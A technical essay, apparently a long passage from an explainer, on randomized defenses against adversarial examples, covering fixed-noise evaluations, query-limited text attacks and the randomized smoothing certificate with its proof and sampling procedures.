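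The randomized version was less robust in every case, including n = 100, the number of copies Cohen and colleagues used for prediction. Its accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts rose, even though the attacker never modified the image. However, Lucas and colleagues counted plain majority votes, and a procedure that abstains on close votes would turn many of these errors into refusals. Their argument that fixing the noise can only help against this attacker holds on average over the choice of noise patterns, but for a particular image, an unlucky choice can make a wrong label permanent.

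### Fixing the noise to see where the robustness comes from

Lucas and colleagues also used fixed noise to test whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 against random and deterministic versions of three defenses. With randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each prediction used at least five noisy copies. The second defense adds noise and then adjusts the image until a model scores it as more realistic. Its two versions were almost equally robust at all four distances tested. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's robustness came from the vote over noisy copies and the second defense's from the adjustment, not from unpredictable noise.

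DiffPure, the third defense, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes dividing measured robustness into the part that remains when the attack and the test use the same fixed randomness, and a residual that arises because randomness makes the attack harder. By this definition, 67 of the 88 points are genuine robustness and 21 are residual.

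The residual may be real, since an attacker who can't predict the noise knows less. But the result with two patterns suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker could ignore one pattern and tailor every image to the other, which would make a third of the predictions under that pattern wrong. Average accuracy would then be at most 83.5%, even if the images never fooled the other pattern. The measured 83% is barely lower, so using both patterns barely improved the attack. An attacker who tailored every image to one pattern would lower accuracy to 67% or less by submitting each image twice.

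A deterministic defense is also easier to check by brute force. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices, of one to six dimensions, of the space around each image using a grid, random points and PGD. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, PGD found 86% of such images and the grid found 95%. The defense had therefore made some adversarial examples harder to find with gradients, but had not removed them.

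Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also evaluate a deterministic version. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this with a theorem showing that a majority vote over draws fixed in advance can retain the random classifier's performance. For randomized smoothing, however, Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the usual certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed noise, because the attacker can tailor an image to those patterns.

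### Attackers with few queries

The case for heuristic noise is strongest when the attacker can't see inside the model and can make only a limited number of queries. Gao and colleagues accept that noise makes it hard for such an attacker to find an image that consistently fools the defense. But they add that the attacker may still be able to work out the transformations from the model's responses and average over them on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations.

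Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, measured the effect of a query limit on text classifiers. The attacks they tested, TextBugger and TextFooler, delete each word in turn to see how much the model's score changes, then alter the words that matter most, mainly by substituting synonyms. The defense, AdvFooler, adds Gaussian noise inside the network, so the attacker gets unreliable scores and picks the wrong words. It needs no retraining and adds 2.6% to the running time. On AG News, a set of short news articles, clean accuracy was 93.7% with AdvFooler and 95.1% without it.

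An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, much as EOT averages gradients. This uses up the query budget, which was 50 queries per word or word fragment. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts each from AG News and IMDB, a set of film reviews.

| Model and attack | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
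| Undefended, ordinary attack | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% |
| AdvFooler, averaged queries, same budget | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% |
| AdvFooler, averaged queries, ten times the budget | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% |

With the ordinary budget, averaging made the attacks weaker because they ran out of queries before finding an adversarial text. With ten times the budget, averaging removed about two-thirds of the defense's benefit on AG News, but accuracy on IMDB remained 29 points above the undefended model's. The defense does offer protection if the service can enforce a query limit, for example by charging for queries or blocking accounts that send too many.

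The protection might shrink against a better attack. Hoang and colleagues note that an attacker who repeats queries to estimate each word's importance would, on average, get nearly the same scores as from the undefended model, but they leave combining this with existing attacks to future work. They also did not test transfer attacks, which build an adversarial text on a substitute model and need few or no queries to the target. The noise that slows an attacker's search can also make the model misclassify a resubmitted text by chance, so a defender who relies on a query limit should count resubmissions towards it.

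### When a random classifier can beat every deterministic one

Whether randomness can help against an attacker with unlimited computation is a theoretical question. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier can outperform it. Their defense picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. They reported 55% accuracy for it under an adaptive PGD attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, noted that recent work had found existing defenses of this kind more vulnerable than their designers had claimed.

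Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when such a mixture helps. They measure adversarial risk, the probability of an error when the attacker chooses the worst change for each input but can't predict the random draw. Suppose that, at some image, classifier A fails only if the attacker brightens the picture and classifier B fails only if he darkens it. Either classifier alone is certain to fail, but if the defender chooses between them by tossing a coin, any single change succeeds only half the time. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which a predictable player always loses. At each input, it is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that he can fool with one change. Their main formula is

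risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

In the paper's small two-class example, the best linear classifiers each have a risk of 1/3. An equal mixture of two of them has an average gap of 1/12, which lowers the risk to 1/4. A mixture has a lower risk than its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. Adding noise to the input also produces a mixture, since each noise value defines a slightly different classifier.

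However, with two classes some deterministic rule always does at least as well as the random one. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier returns class 1. Returning class 1 with this probability is the same as drawing a threshold α uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning class 1 if h(x) > α. For an input of class 1, the attacker's best move against every threshold is to make h as small as possible, so a mixture of threshold rules has no matching penny gap. The mixture's risk is at least the average risk of the threshold rules, and the best threshold rule has a risk no higher than that average. In the example with a risk of 1/4, at least one of the rules "class 1 if both classifiers agree on it" and "class 1 if at least one says so" therefore does at least as well as the coin toss. For a classifier with noisy inputs, the deterministic rule is a vote with a suitable threshold,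 which need not be one half. In the one-dimensional example, the vote was right on 69.1% of inputs under attack, compared with 63.8% for a single draw, which is consistent with this result.

The result does not extend to three or more classes. With three equally common inputs, one from each class, an attacker might be able to move any two to a shared point but not all three. A deterministic classifier can give each shared point only one label, so at most one of the three inputs is safe and the risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two possible labels at each shared point with equal probability, which lowers the risk to 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) constructs several data distributions in which randomization significantly reduces the lowest achievable risk, and identifies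 three conditions that the data must meet for this to happen. These distributions are artificial, so they show that the advantage is possible but not that it occurs with photographs.

This advantage also depends on the attacker having only one attempt. If he can submit each of the three inputs twice, he fools the random classifier with probability at least 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the deterministic classifier.

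## Why randomized smoothing holds against every attack within its radius

The certificate for randomized smoothing depends on how often the base classifier gives the same label to noisy copies of an image. If it does so often enough, an attacker who moves the image a short distance in any direction can't change the most common label. Cohen and colleagues found an exact formula for this distance, and the proof for two classes takes only a few steps.

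### The theorem

Let x be the image, f the base classifier and z Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input value. Let A be the class that f returns most often for x + z. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of A and pB an upper bound on the probability of every other class, with pA at least as large as pB. Then the smoothed classifier g returns A for x + δ, for every change δ whose ℓ2 length ‖δ‖ is less than

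R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 in 90% of draws. Multiplying by σ turns the result into a distance between images. The theorem requires only bounds on the two probabilities, which the defender can estimate by sampling.

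With two classes, pB can be set to 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

This shorter form is also valid with more than two classes, because no other class can have a larger share than 1 − pA, but it can give a much smaller radius. Suppose σ = 0.5, the leading class has 60% of the vote and no other class has more than 10%. The full formula gives a radius of 0.38, and the shorter form gives 0.13.

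### The proof for two classes

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x as A and the rest as B. An attacker moves the image by δ, so the noisy copies now follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x + δ. We need to show that f still labels more than half of them as A, knowing only the percentages at x.

We consider every classifier that gives A at least 90% of the vote at x, and look for the one that gives A the smallest share at x + δ. If A still has a majority there under that classifier, it also has one under f.

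To find the worst classifier, compare how common each noisy image t is before and after the move. The ratio of the two probability densities, after divided by before, is

exp( δ·(t − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(t − x) is the dot product. The ratio depends only on how far t lies from x in the direction of δ. Images further in that direction become more common, and images on the other side become rarer. The table shows this for a move of length 0.4.

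| Position along δ, measured from x | Share of copies before the move | Share after the move | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 15.9% | 3.6% | 0.23 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 34.1% | 17.6% | 0.52 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 34.1% | 36.7% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.64 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.80 |
| Above 0.64 | 10.0% | 31.5% | 3.15 |

The worst classifier must label 90% of the copies before the move as A. A's vote after the move is lowest if those copies are the ones that become rarest, so the classifier labels images A in order of increasing ratio until it reaches 90%. This makes the first four rows A and the last row B. The A region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to δ. After the move, A has 68.5% of the vote.

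Any other choice leaves A with at least as large a share of the copies after the move. Suppose a classifier switches 5% of the original copies from A to B in the third row and, to keep A's original share the same, switches another 5% from B to A in the last row. After the move, A loses at most 8.1 percentage points from the first switch, because no image in the third row became more than 1.62 times as common. It gains at least 10 points from the second, because every image in the last row became at least twice as common.

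The general version of this argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 to find the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Let S be the half-space and c the ratio at its boundary. Write P for probabilities before the move and P′ for probabilities after it. Then

P′(A) − P′(S) = P′(A, outside S) − P′(B, inside S)
≥ c · [P(A, outside S) − P(B, inside S)]
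= c · [P(A) − P(S)] ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because images outside S became at least c times as common, while those inside became at most c times as common. The last inequality holds because, before the move, f gives A at least as large a share as S has. So after the move, f still gives A at least as large a share as the half-space S has. The argument also works if f is itself random.

It remains to calculate the half-space's share. In the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, or 0.64 in the example. The move brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of A falls to

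Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which proves the theorem for two classes.

The number of pixels does not appear in the result. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, which is 43 times the certified radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such large noise "drowns out" the attacker's small change. The proof shows more precisely that only the noise in the direction of δ matters, and a move of 0.4 shifts it by less than one standard deviation. The distributions before and after the move therefore overlap heavily, so no classifier can treat them very differently.

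### The guarantee applies to the vote

The same formula gives the smallest share that A can have at a given distance. The table continues the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, for which R = 0.64.

| Distance moved | Smallest possible share for A | Highest possible error rate of a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 55% |

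At a distance of 0.4, the smoothed classifier is certain to return A, but a defense that labels only one noisy copy could be wrong up to 32% of the time. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys the one-copy defense to save computation therefore loses the guarantee, even though the network and the noise are the same.

Near the edge of the radius, A's lead can be too small for a finite vote to settle. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could instead certify a radius within which A keeps a margin over its rivals. For two classes, the proof already gives the answer. A keeps a share of more than q at every distance below

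σ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

In the example, A keeps more than 60% of the vote up to a distance of 0.51. A defender who cares about abstentions as well as wrong answers could report this radius along with the usual one.

### Several classes and average scores

With more than two classes, the proof uses two half-spaces. One gives the smallest share that A can have after the move, as before. The other collects the images whose probability grows by the largest factor, and gives the largest share that another class B can have, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). On the Φ⁻¹ scale, A can lose ‖δ‖/σ while B gains the same amount, so the gap between them can shrink by 2‖δ‖/σ and close when ‖δ‖ reaches R. This is why the full formula divides σ by two.

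The winner may then have much less than half of the vote. In the example where A has 60% and its closest rival at most 10%, both could have about 30% at the edge of the radius. The smoothed classifier still returns A everywhere inside the radius, but near the edge a single draw could be wrong nearly 70% of the time.

*Lecture 14* (2019), lecture notes on certified defenses, proves the theorem in another way that also covers averages of probability scores. Let h(t) be a network's score, between 0 and 1, for some class on the image t, and let H(x) be the average of this score over noisy copies of x. Moving x by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(H(x)) by at most d/σ. (The notes print the constant as σ instead of 1/σ, but Cohen and colleagues give the correct value.) In the proof, the score function whose average changes fastest is again a half-space, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

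Applying this limit to the leading class and its rival gives the same formula for R, with average scores in place of vote shares. Counting labels is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. A network that adds up scores, like that of Liu and colleagues, can therefore be certified too, provided the defender estimates the average scores and predicts the class with the highest one.

The certificates for the vote and for the average belong to different classifiers. In the earlier example, class A has 60% of the vote but class B has the higher average score, 0.674. With σ = 0.5, the voting classifier predicts A with a certified radius of 0.13, and the averaging classifier predicts B with a certified radius of 0.23. Both certificates are correct, but they don't show which label is right.

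### How much larger the true radius can be

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is tight. For every δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these vote shares at x but makes g return a different class at x + δ. With two classes, the half-space from the proof is such a classifier. In the example, it gives A only 45% of the vote at a distance of 0.7. A defender who wants a larger certified radius must therefore raise the vote share, use more noise without losing too much of that share, or learn something else about the base classifier.

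Even though the bound is tight in this sense, an attacker may still fail beyond R, because the actual network may be much more robust than the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The base classifier returns B inside an interval around zero and A everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0 get the label A, so the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. But B's share of the vote is largest at zero, since moving in either direction shifts the noise away from the interval. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

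The certificate is exact when the base classifier is linear and has two classes. Smoothing such a classifier changes none of its predictions, and R equals the distance from x to the decision boundary at every noise level. More noise doesn't make the classifier more robust, because it lowers the vote by just enough to leave the radius unchanged. For an image 0.64 from the boundary, the top class gets 90% of the vote at σ = 0.5 and 99.5% at σ = 0.25, and both give a radius of 0.64.

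### Comparison with the earlier bounds

Cohen et al. restate the earlier bounds by Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. in their own notation, so all three bounds can be compared on the same vote.

The condition that Lecuyer and colleagues took from differential privacy now has β and γ in place of ε and δ, because δ stands for the change to the image. The prediction is safe at distance d if, for some β between 0 and 1,

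pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ, where γ = 1.25 · exp( −σ²β²/(2d²) ).

The defender chooses the β that gives the largest d. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the best β is about 0.94, and the radius is about 0.20. Because β can't exceed 1, the radius can't exceed 0.57σ, even if the vote is unanimous.

For the bound of Li and colleagues, the Rényi divergence between the noise distributions before and after the move is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²) at order a. Their radius is

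σ · √( −(2/a) · log(1 − pA − pB + 2M) ), where M = ( (pA^(1−a) + pB^(1−a))/2 )^(1/(1−a)).

The defender chooses the order a > 0 that makes the radius largest. The appendix of Cohen and colleagues' paper prints the outer power in M as 1 − a instead of 1/(1 − a). The printed version can't be right, because a power of 1 − a would give a positive radius even to a tied vote.

The table gives the radius from each formula at σ = 0.5, with pB = 1 − pA.

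| Share of the leading class | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

All three certificates are valid, but their radii differ because the proofs use different amounts of information about the noise. The privacy inequality is looser partly because of the constant 1.25 and the limit on β. The Rényi divergence reduces the difference between the two distributions to one number, while the half-space argument uses their exact shapes. Its radius is more than three times that of Lecuyer and colleagues at every vote in the table, but only 20 to 25% larger than that of Li and colleagues.

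*Lecture 14* gives a simple explanation for the limit on the radius of Lecuyer and colleagues. If one bounds how fast the average score H can change, without applying Φ⁻¹, the gap between two classes is at most 1, so the certified radius never exceeds 0.63σ. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the gap can grow without limit as the vote approaches 100%. The notes suggest that both earlier bounds lack this growth, but the radius of Li and colleagues also grows without limit, though more slowly.

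### Why the choice of attack no longer matters

If a perturbed image is within R of x, the theorem guarantees that g returns the same class for both, however the attacker found the image. This covers even perturbations that no known algorithm could find. Disputes about EOT attacks, by contrast, concern how well the attacker searched for δ, such as whether the attack took enough steps, averaged enough draws, used a good gradient and maximized the right loss.

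A better attack sharply lowered the accuracy under attack of Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defense. A valid certified accuracy can't fall this way, because its calculation doesn't use an attack. Evaluators also don't have to decide how many wrong predictions make an attack successful, because g is deterministic and either returns another class for x + δ or doesn't.

The proof also requires no access to the base classifier's internals, which matters because methods that analyse them are hard to apply to large networks. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019, no exact verification method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values computed between input and output. Approximate methods could handle larger networks, but not ones that performed well on ImageNet. They also either required particular kinds of layers or needed extensive changes to support new ones.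 On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest of three approximate methods, using the same small network. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, although its certificates hold only with high probability, while the other method's are deterministic.

A base classifier can therefore include JPEG compression, random cropping or any other operation that would obstruct a gradient attack. A defender could even include all of BaRT's random transformations, add Gaussian noise to the image before applying them, and certify the vote. The certificate would be valid, but useful only if a large majority of votes still went to the right class.

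Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied the theorem to two 8-billion-parameter language models that read a text description of network traffic and label it as normal or as a type of attack. Li added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, so the certificate covers only changes to those features. The program then cuts off values outside the valid range and writes the rest into a prompt. Because these steps come after the noise, they count as part of the base classifier and don't affect the proof.

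The theorem holds for any base classifier, but Li's results show that certified accuracy depends on how well the classifier handles noise. Li tested both models on two datasets at σ = 0.25. Without training on noisy inputs, they had certified accuracies of only 14% to 57% at a radius of 0.05, because they too rarely gave the right label a clear majority. Fine-tuning on noisy copies raised this to between 68% and 100%. Li also overstates the result of Cohen and colleagues by calling their radius optimal among all noise-based methods, although they proved it tight only for Gaussian noise.

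Certification still requires some assumptions about the attacker. The proof assumes that when the attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x + δ. This is true only if the defender draws the noise independently of δ, so the certificate fails if the attacker knows the draws in advance. The defender must also use the same noise level for certification and prediction, and the attacker's limit must be an ℓ2 distance or be validly converted to one.

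### What EOT is still useful for

EOT is still useful for finding mistakes in an implementation. An evaluator can use it to attack the smoothed classifier on certified images, staying within each image's certified radius R, for example at 0.9R. If another class clearly wins the vote under fresh noise at the attacked image, the certificate is false. A few false certificates could be due to sampling chance, but more than the failure probability α can account for would indicate an error in the implementation.

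A developer could plausibly report the wrong radius by confusing pixel scales. Many image classifiers standardize their input by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the developer adds noise with σ = 0.5 after this step, σ is only about 0.1 on the original scale. With a 90% vote, the theorem then supports a radius of only 0.13 in the original pixels, but a developer who overlooks the rescaling would report 0.64. An attack between these distances might expose the mistake. Cohen and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments by adding noise to the original image and making standardization the first layer of the base classifier.

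A failed attack wouldn't prove the implementation correct, because the network might happen to be robust well beyond 0.13 or the attack might be weak. The developer should therefore also check the noise and the units directly, which is easy and doesn't depend on finding an adversarial example.

EOT can also help measure how far the true radius extends beyond the certified one. Cohen and colleagues tried this with σ = 0.25 on ImageNet images that the smoothed classifier had labelled correctly and certified to some radius R. They ran 20 steps of PGD, averaging gradients over 1,000 noise draws at each step. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R. They did not report an attack inside R.

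The certificate was therefore within a factor of two of the true radius for at least 53% of the images, and within a factor of 1.5 for at least 17%. The other images may be robust to larger changes, or a stronger attack might have succeeded on them. With steps of length 0.1, the attack could move an image by at most 2.0. If each certificate used the paper's usual 100,000 samples, R could be as large as 0.98, and the attack could reach a distance of 2R only if almost every step pointed in the same direction.

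The attack also maximized the wrong quantity, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It maximized the average loss over the noisy copies, but an attacker needs to change the vote. A higher average loss does not always mean more votes for the wrong class, as this invented example with two classes shows.

| Change to the image | Score of the right class on noisy copies | Average loss | Loss of the average score | Winner of the vote |
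|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 on 40%, 0.90 on 60% | 1.91 | 0.61 | right class |
| Second | 0.45 on all | 0.80 | 0.80 | wrong class |

An attack that maximizes the average loss selects the first change, because a few very confident errors outweigh everything else, even though that change fails and the second one fools every copy. Averaging the scores before calculating the loss, much as Sitawarin and colleagues did, makes the attack select the second change. Therefore, 17% and 53% are lower bounds on the share of images that have an adversarial example at those distances.

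Attackers can also use the theorem, since it certifies wrong predictions as well as right ones. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, measured an attack's strength by the radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction is certified around the adversarial example. A larger radius means that the wrong class wins the vote by a wider margin. They built regions in which a separate verifier had proved that every image fools the undefended network, and tested the middle of each region against smoothing. On five small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, individual attacks from the same search had on average 16% to 48% of the strength of these central examples. The comparison left out images whose attack distance was more than a third larger than their certified radius, so it covers only images for which an attack could succeed fairly close to that radius.

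Certifying both images provides another check on the implementation. If g returns A everywhere within R of the original image and B everywhere within R′ of the adversarial one, the two regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least R + R′ apart. If the original has a radius of 0.64 and an adversarial example 0.75 away has a radius of 0.20, the radii add up to 0.84, so at least one of the certificates is false.

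## Computing a certificate by sampling

To use the radius formula, the defender has to estimate the leading class's vote share by classifying noisy copies of the input and counting the labels. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures: CERTIFY, which returns a class and a radius, and PREDICT, which returns only a class but takes much less computation.

### The CERTIFY procedure

CERTIFY takes an image, a base classifier, a noise level σ and three settings, n₀, n and α.

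1. Label n₀ noisy copies of the image and take the most common label, A, as a guess at the top class.
2. Label n new noisy copies and count how many of them, k, get the label A.
3. Use k and n to compute a lower confidence bound pA on the true share of A.
4. If pA is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

The defaults are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. With these settings, a run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction changes.

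Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Voráček defines as

pA = inf{ p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α }.

This is the smallest share that could plausibly have produced the count. If the true share were any lower, k or more labels of A would turn up in at most one run in 1,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) writes the same bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which most statistics packages can compute in one call.

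Suppose that σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies in step 2 get the label A.

| Draws (n) | Labels of A (k) | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 91.1% | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 97.6% | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 98.7% | 1.106 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 98.9% | 1.145 |
| unlimited | 99% | 99% | 1.163 |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 draws takes a hundred times as much computation and increases the radius by 16%. Unlimited draws would add less than another 2%.

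The guess in step 1 doesn't have to be reliable. If it is wrong, A gets less than half of the vote in step 2, and CERTIFY almost always abstains. For an image whose vote splits 60 to 40, a wrong guess leads CERTIFY to abstain in about 2% of runs, although the image could have been certified to a small radius.

Step 2 needs new draws because the count of the class that came first in a sample is probably a little higher than its true share of the vote. If two classes each have exactly half of the vote on an image, no certificate for that image can be valid. With new draws, the bound for the guessed class exceeds one half in at most 0.1% of runs. If the defender reuses one sample for both steps, an unusually high count for either class produces a false certificate, and the limit doubles to 0.2%. Choosing among more results raises the chance further. A defender who runs CERTIFY ten times on an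 image and keeps the largest radius can raise the chance of a false certificate to about 1%.

CERTIFY uses the shorter form of the radius formula, so it abstains whenever the leading class has less than half of the vote, even if its lead is large. If the leading class had 45% of the vote, every other class had at most 10%, and σ were 0.5, the full formula would give a radius of 0.29. To certify that radius, the defender would also have to bound the other classes' shares and divide α among the bounds.

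### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the bound stays below 100%. It equals α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 1.50σ with 100 draws, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ would take about 10⁵ draws, which is the right order of magnitude, but the formula gives 218,000. Certifying 5σ would take 24 million.

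This explains why most published curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero after falling gradually as the radius grows. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the drop comes at a radius of 1.91. A limit of the sampling causes the drop, and the classifier may be robust well beyond that radius.

Lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million only slightly reduces the ceiling on the certified radius for 100,000 draws, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

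Voráček notes that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary, especially near the ceiling. With 100 draws, the bound cannot exceed 93%, so if the true share is higher than that, the chance of a false certificate is zero instead of the permitted 0.1%. His alternative draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, which brings the error rate to exactly α. He proves that no other valid bound is tighter. When all draws agree, the new bound is (α/w)^(1/n) if w is larger than α. At w = 0.5, it raises the ceiling from 1.50σ to 1.55σ for 100 draws, and from 3.81σ to 3.84σ for 100,000. The gain is small, and the same counts can now give different radii, so the guarantee no longer holds if a defender redraws w until he gets a radius he likes.

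### PREDICT and forced abstention

A deployed system often needs only the smoothed classifier's label. PREDICT labels n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common classes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split this uneven. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction is at most α. Because the test is two-sided, it allows for either class having come out ahead, so PREDICT can use the same sample to find the leading class and test its lead.

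If only two classes receive votes, PREDICT returns the leader only if it has at least 67% of 100 draws, 55.3% of 1,000 or 51.7% of 10,000. Unlike CERTIFY, PREDICT doesn't require a majority. A class with 40 votes out of 100 easily passes its test if the runner-up has 10.

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 draws, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%.

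The two procedures work together. If CERTIFY has correctly certified an image to radius R and an attacker submits a version within R, PREDICT returns a wrong class with a probability of at most α. But the attacker can still force it to abstain, and the number of draws affects how far he must move the image. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a 90% vote and a radius of 0.64, PREDICT abstains about this often for the worst base classifier:

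| Distance moved | Share of the right class | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 0.40 | 68% | 33% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.60 | 53% | over 99% | 90% | under 0.1% |
| 0.63 | 51% | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

Abstention rates on ordinary images are therefore a poor guide to abstention rates under attack. In this example, PREDICT abstains at most 0.1% of the time up to a distance of about 0.2 with 100 draws, 0.5 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 10,000.

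### Common mistakes

Reusing draws is the first of four common mistakes. A less obvious form is tuning a threshold on noisy copies and then validating it on the same copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, avoid this by choosing a threshold with one set of noise draws and checking it with another. They can use the same images in both stages because only the noise has to be new.

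Another mistake is to certify at one noise level and deploy at another. Each σ defines a different smoothed classifier, so a certificate obtained at σ = 0.5 does not apply to a system that adds noise with σ = 0.25, even if the second system is more accurate. Choosing the σ that gives each image the largest radius also invalidates the certificate, because the attacked image might lead the system to choose a different σ, and the theorem holds only when σ is the same at x and x + δ.

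The third mistake is to read α as an error rate for the whole test set, when it applies to each image separately. If every certificate had the full 0.1% chance of being false, a set of 500 would have a 39% chance of containing at least one false certificate, and a set of 10,000 would almost certainly contain some. To keep the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 below 0.1%, the defender can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each image. This lowers the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify to 3.60σ. Published accuracies usually don't include this correction. Cohen and colleagues call theirs "approximate" for this reason, and found that the difference is negligible when α is small.

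Finally, a deployed system may receive an image that an attacker has already changed, although developers sometimes assume that the image they certify is clean, as it is in a benchmark. A certificate still helps in this case. If the smoothed classifier is constant within r of the received image and the attacker moved the original by less than r, the classifier gives the original the same label. The attack therefore did not change the label, but the label may still be wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that this reasoning needs care when undoing a change requires a different kind of change. For example, if an attacker can insert words into a text, the defender must certify the received text against deletions.

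The check on received images is also harder to pass than benchmark figures suggest. Moving an image by a distance d can reduce its certified radius by up to d. Suppose a system accepts only images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and an attacker can move images by up to 0.5. An attacked image is then sure to pass only if the original had a radius of at least 1.0. The ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy at 0.5 used σ = 0.25, so it cannot certify a radius above 0.95. Its labels for those 49% of images will not change under attack, but the system may still reject the attacked versions.

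All of these calculations also assume exact arithmetic and independent Gaussian draws, which real software only approximates.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

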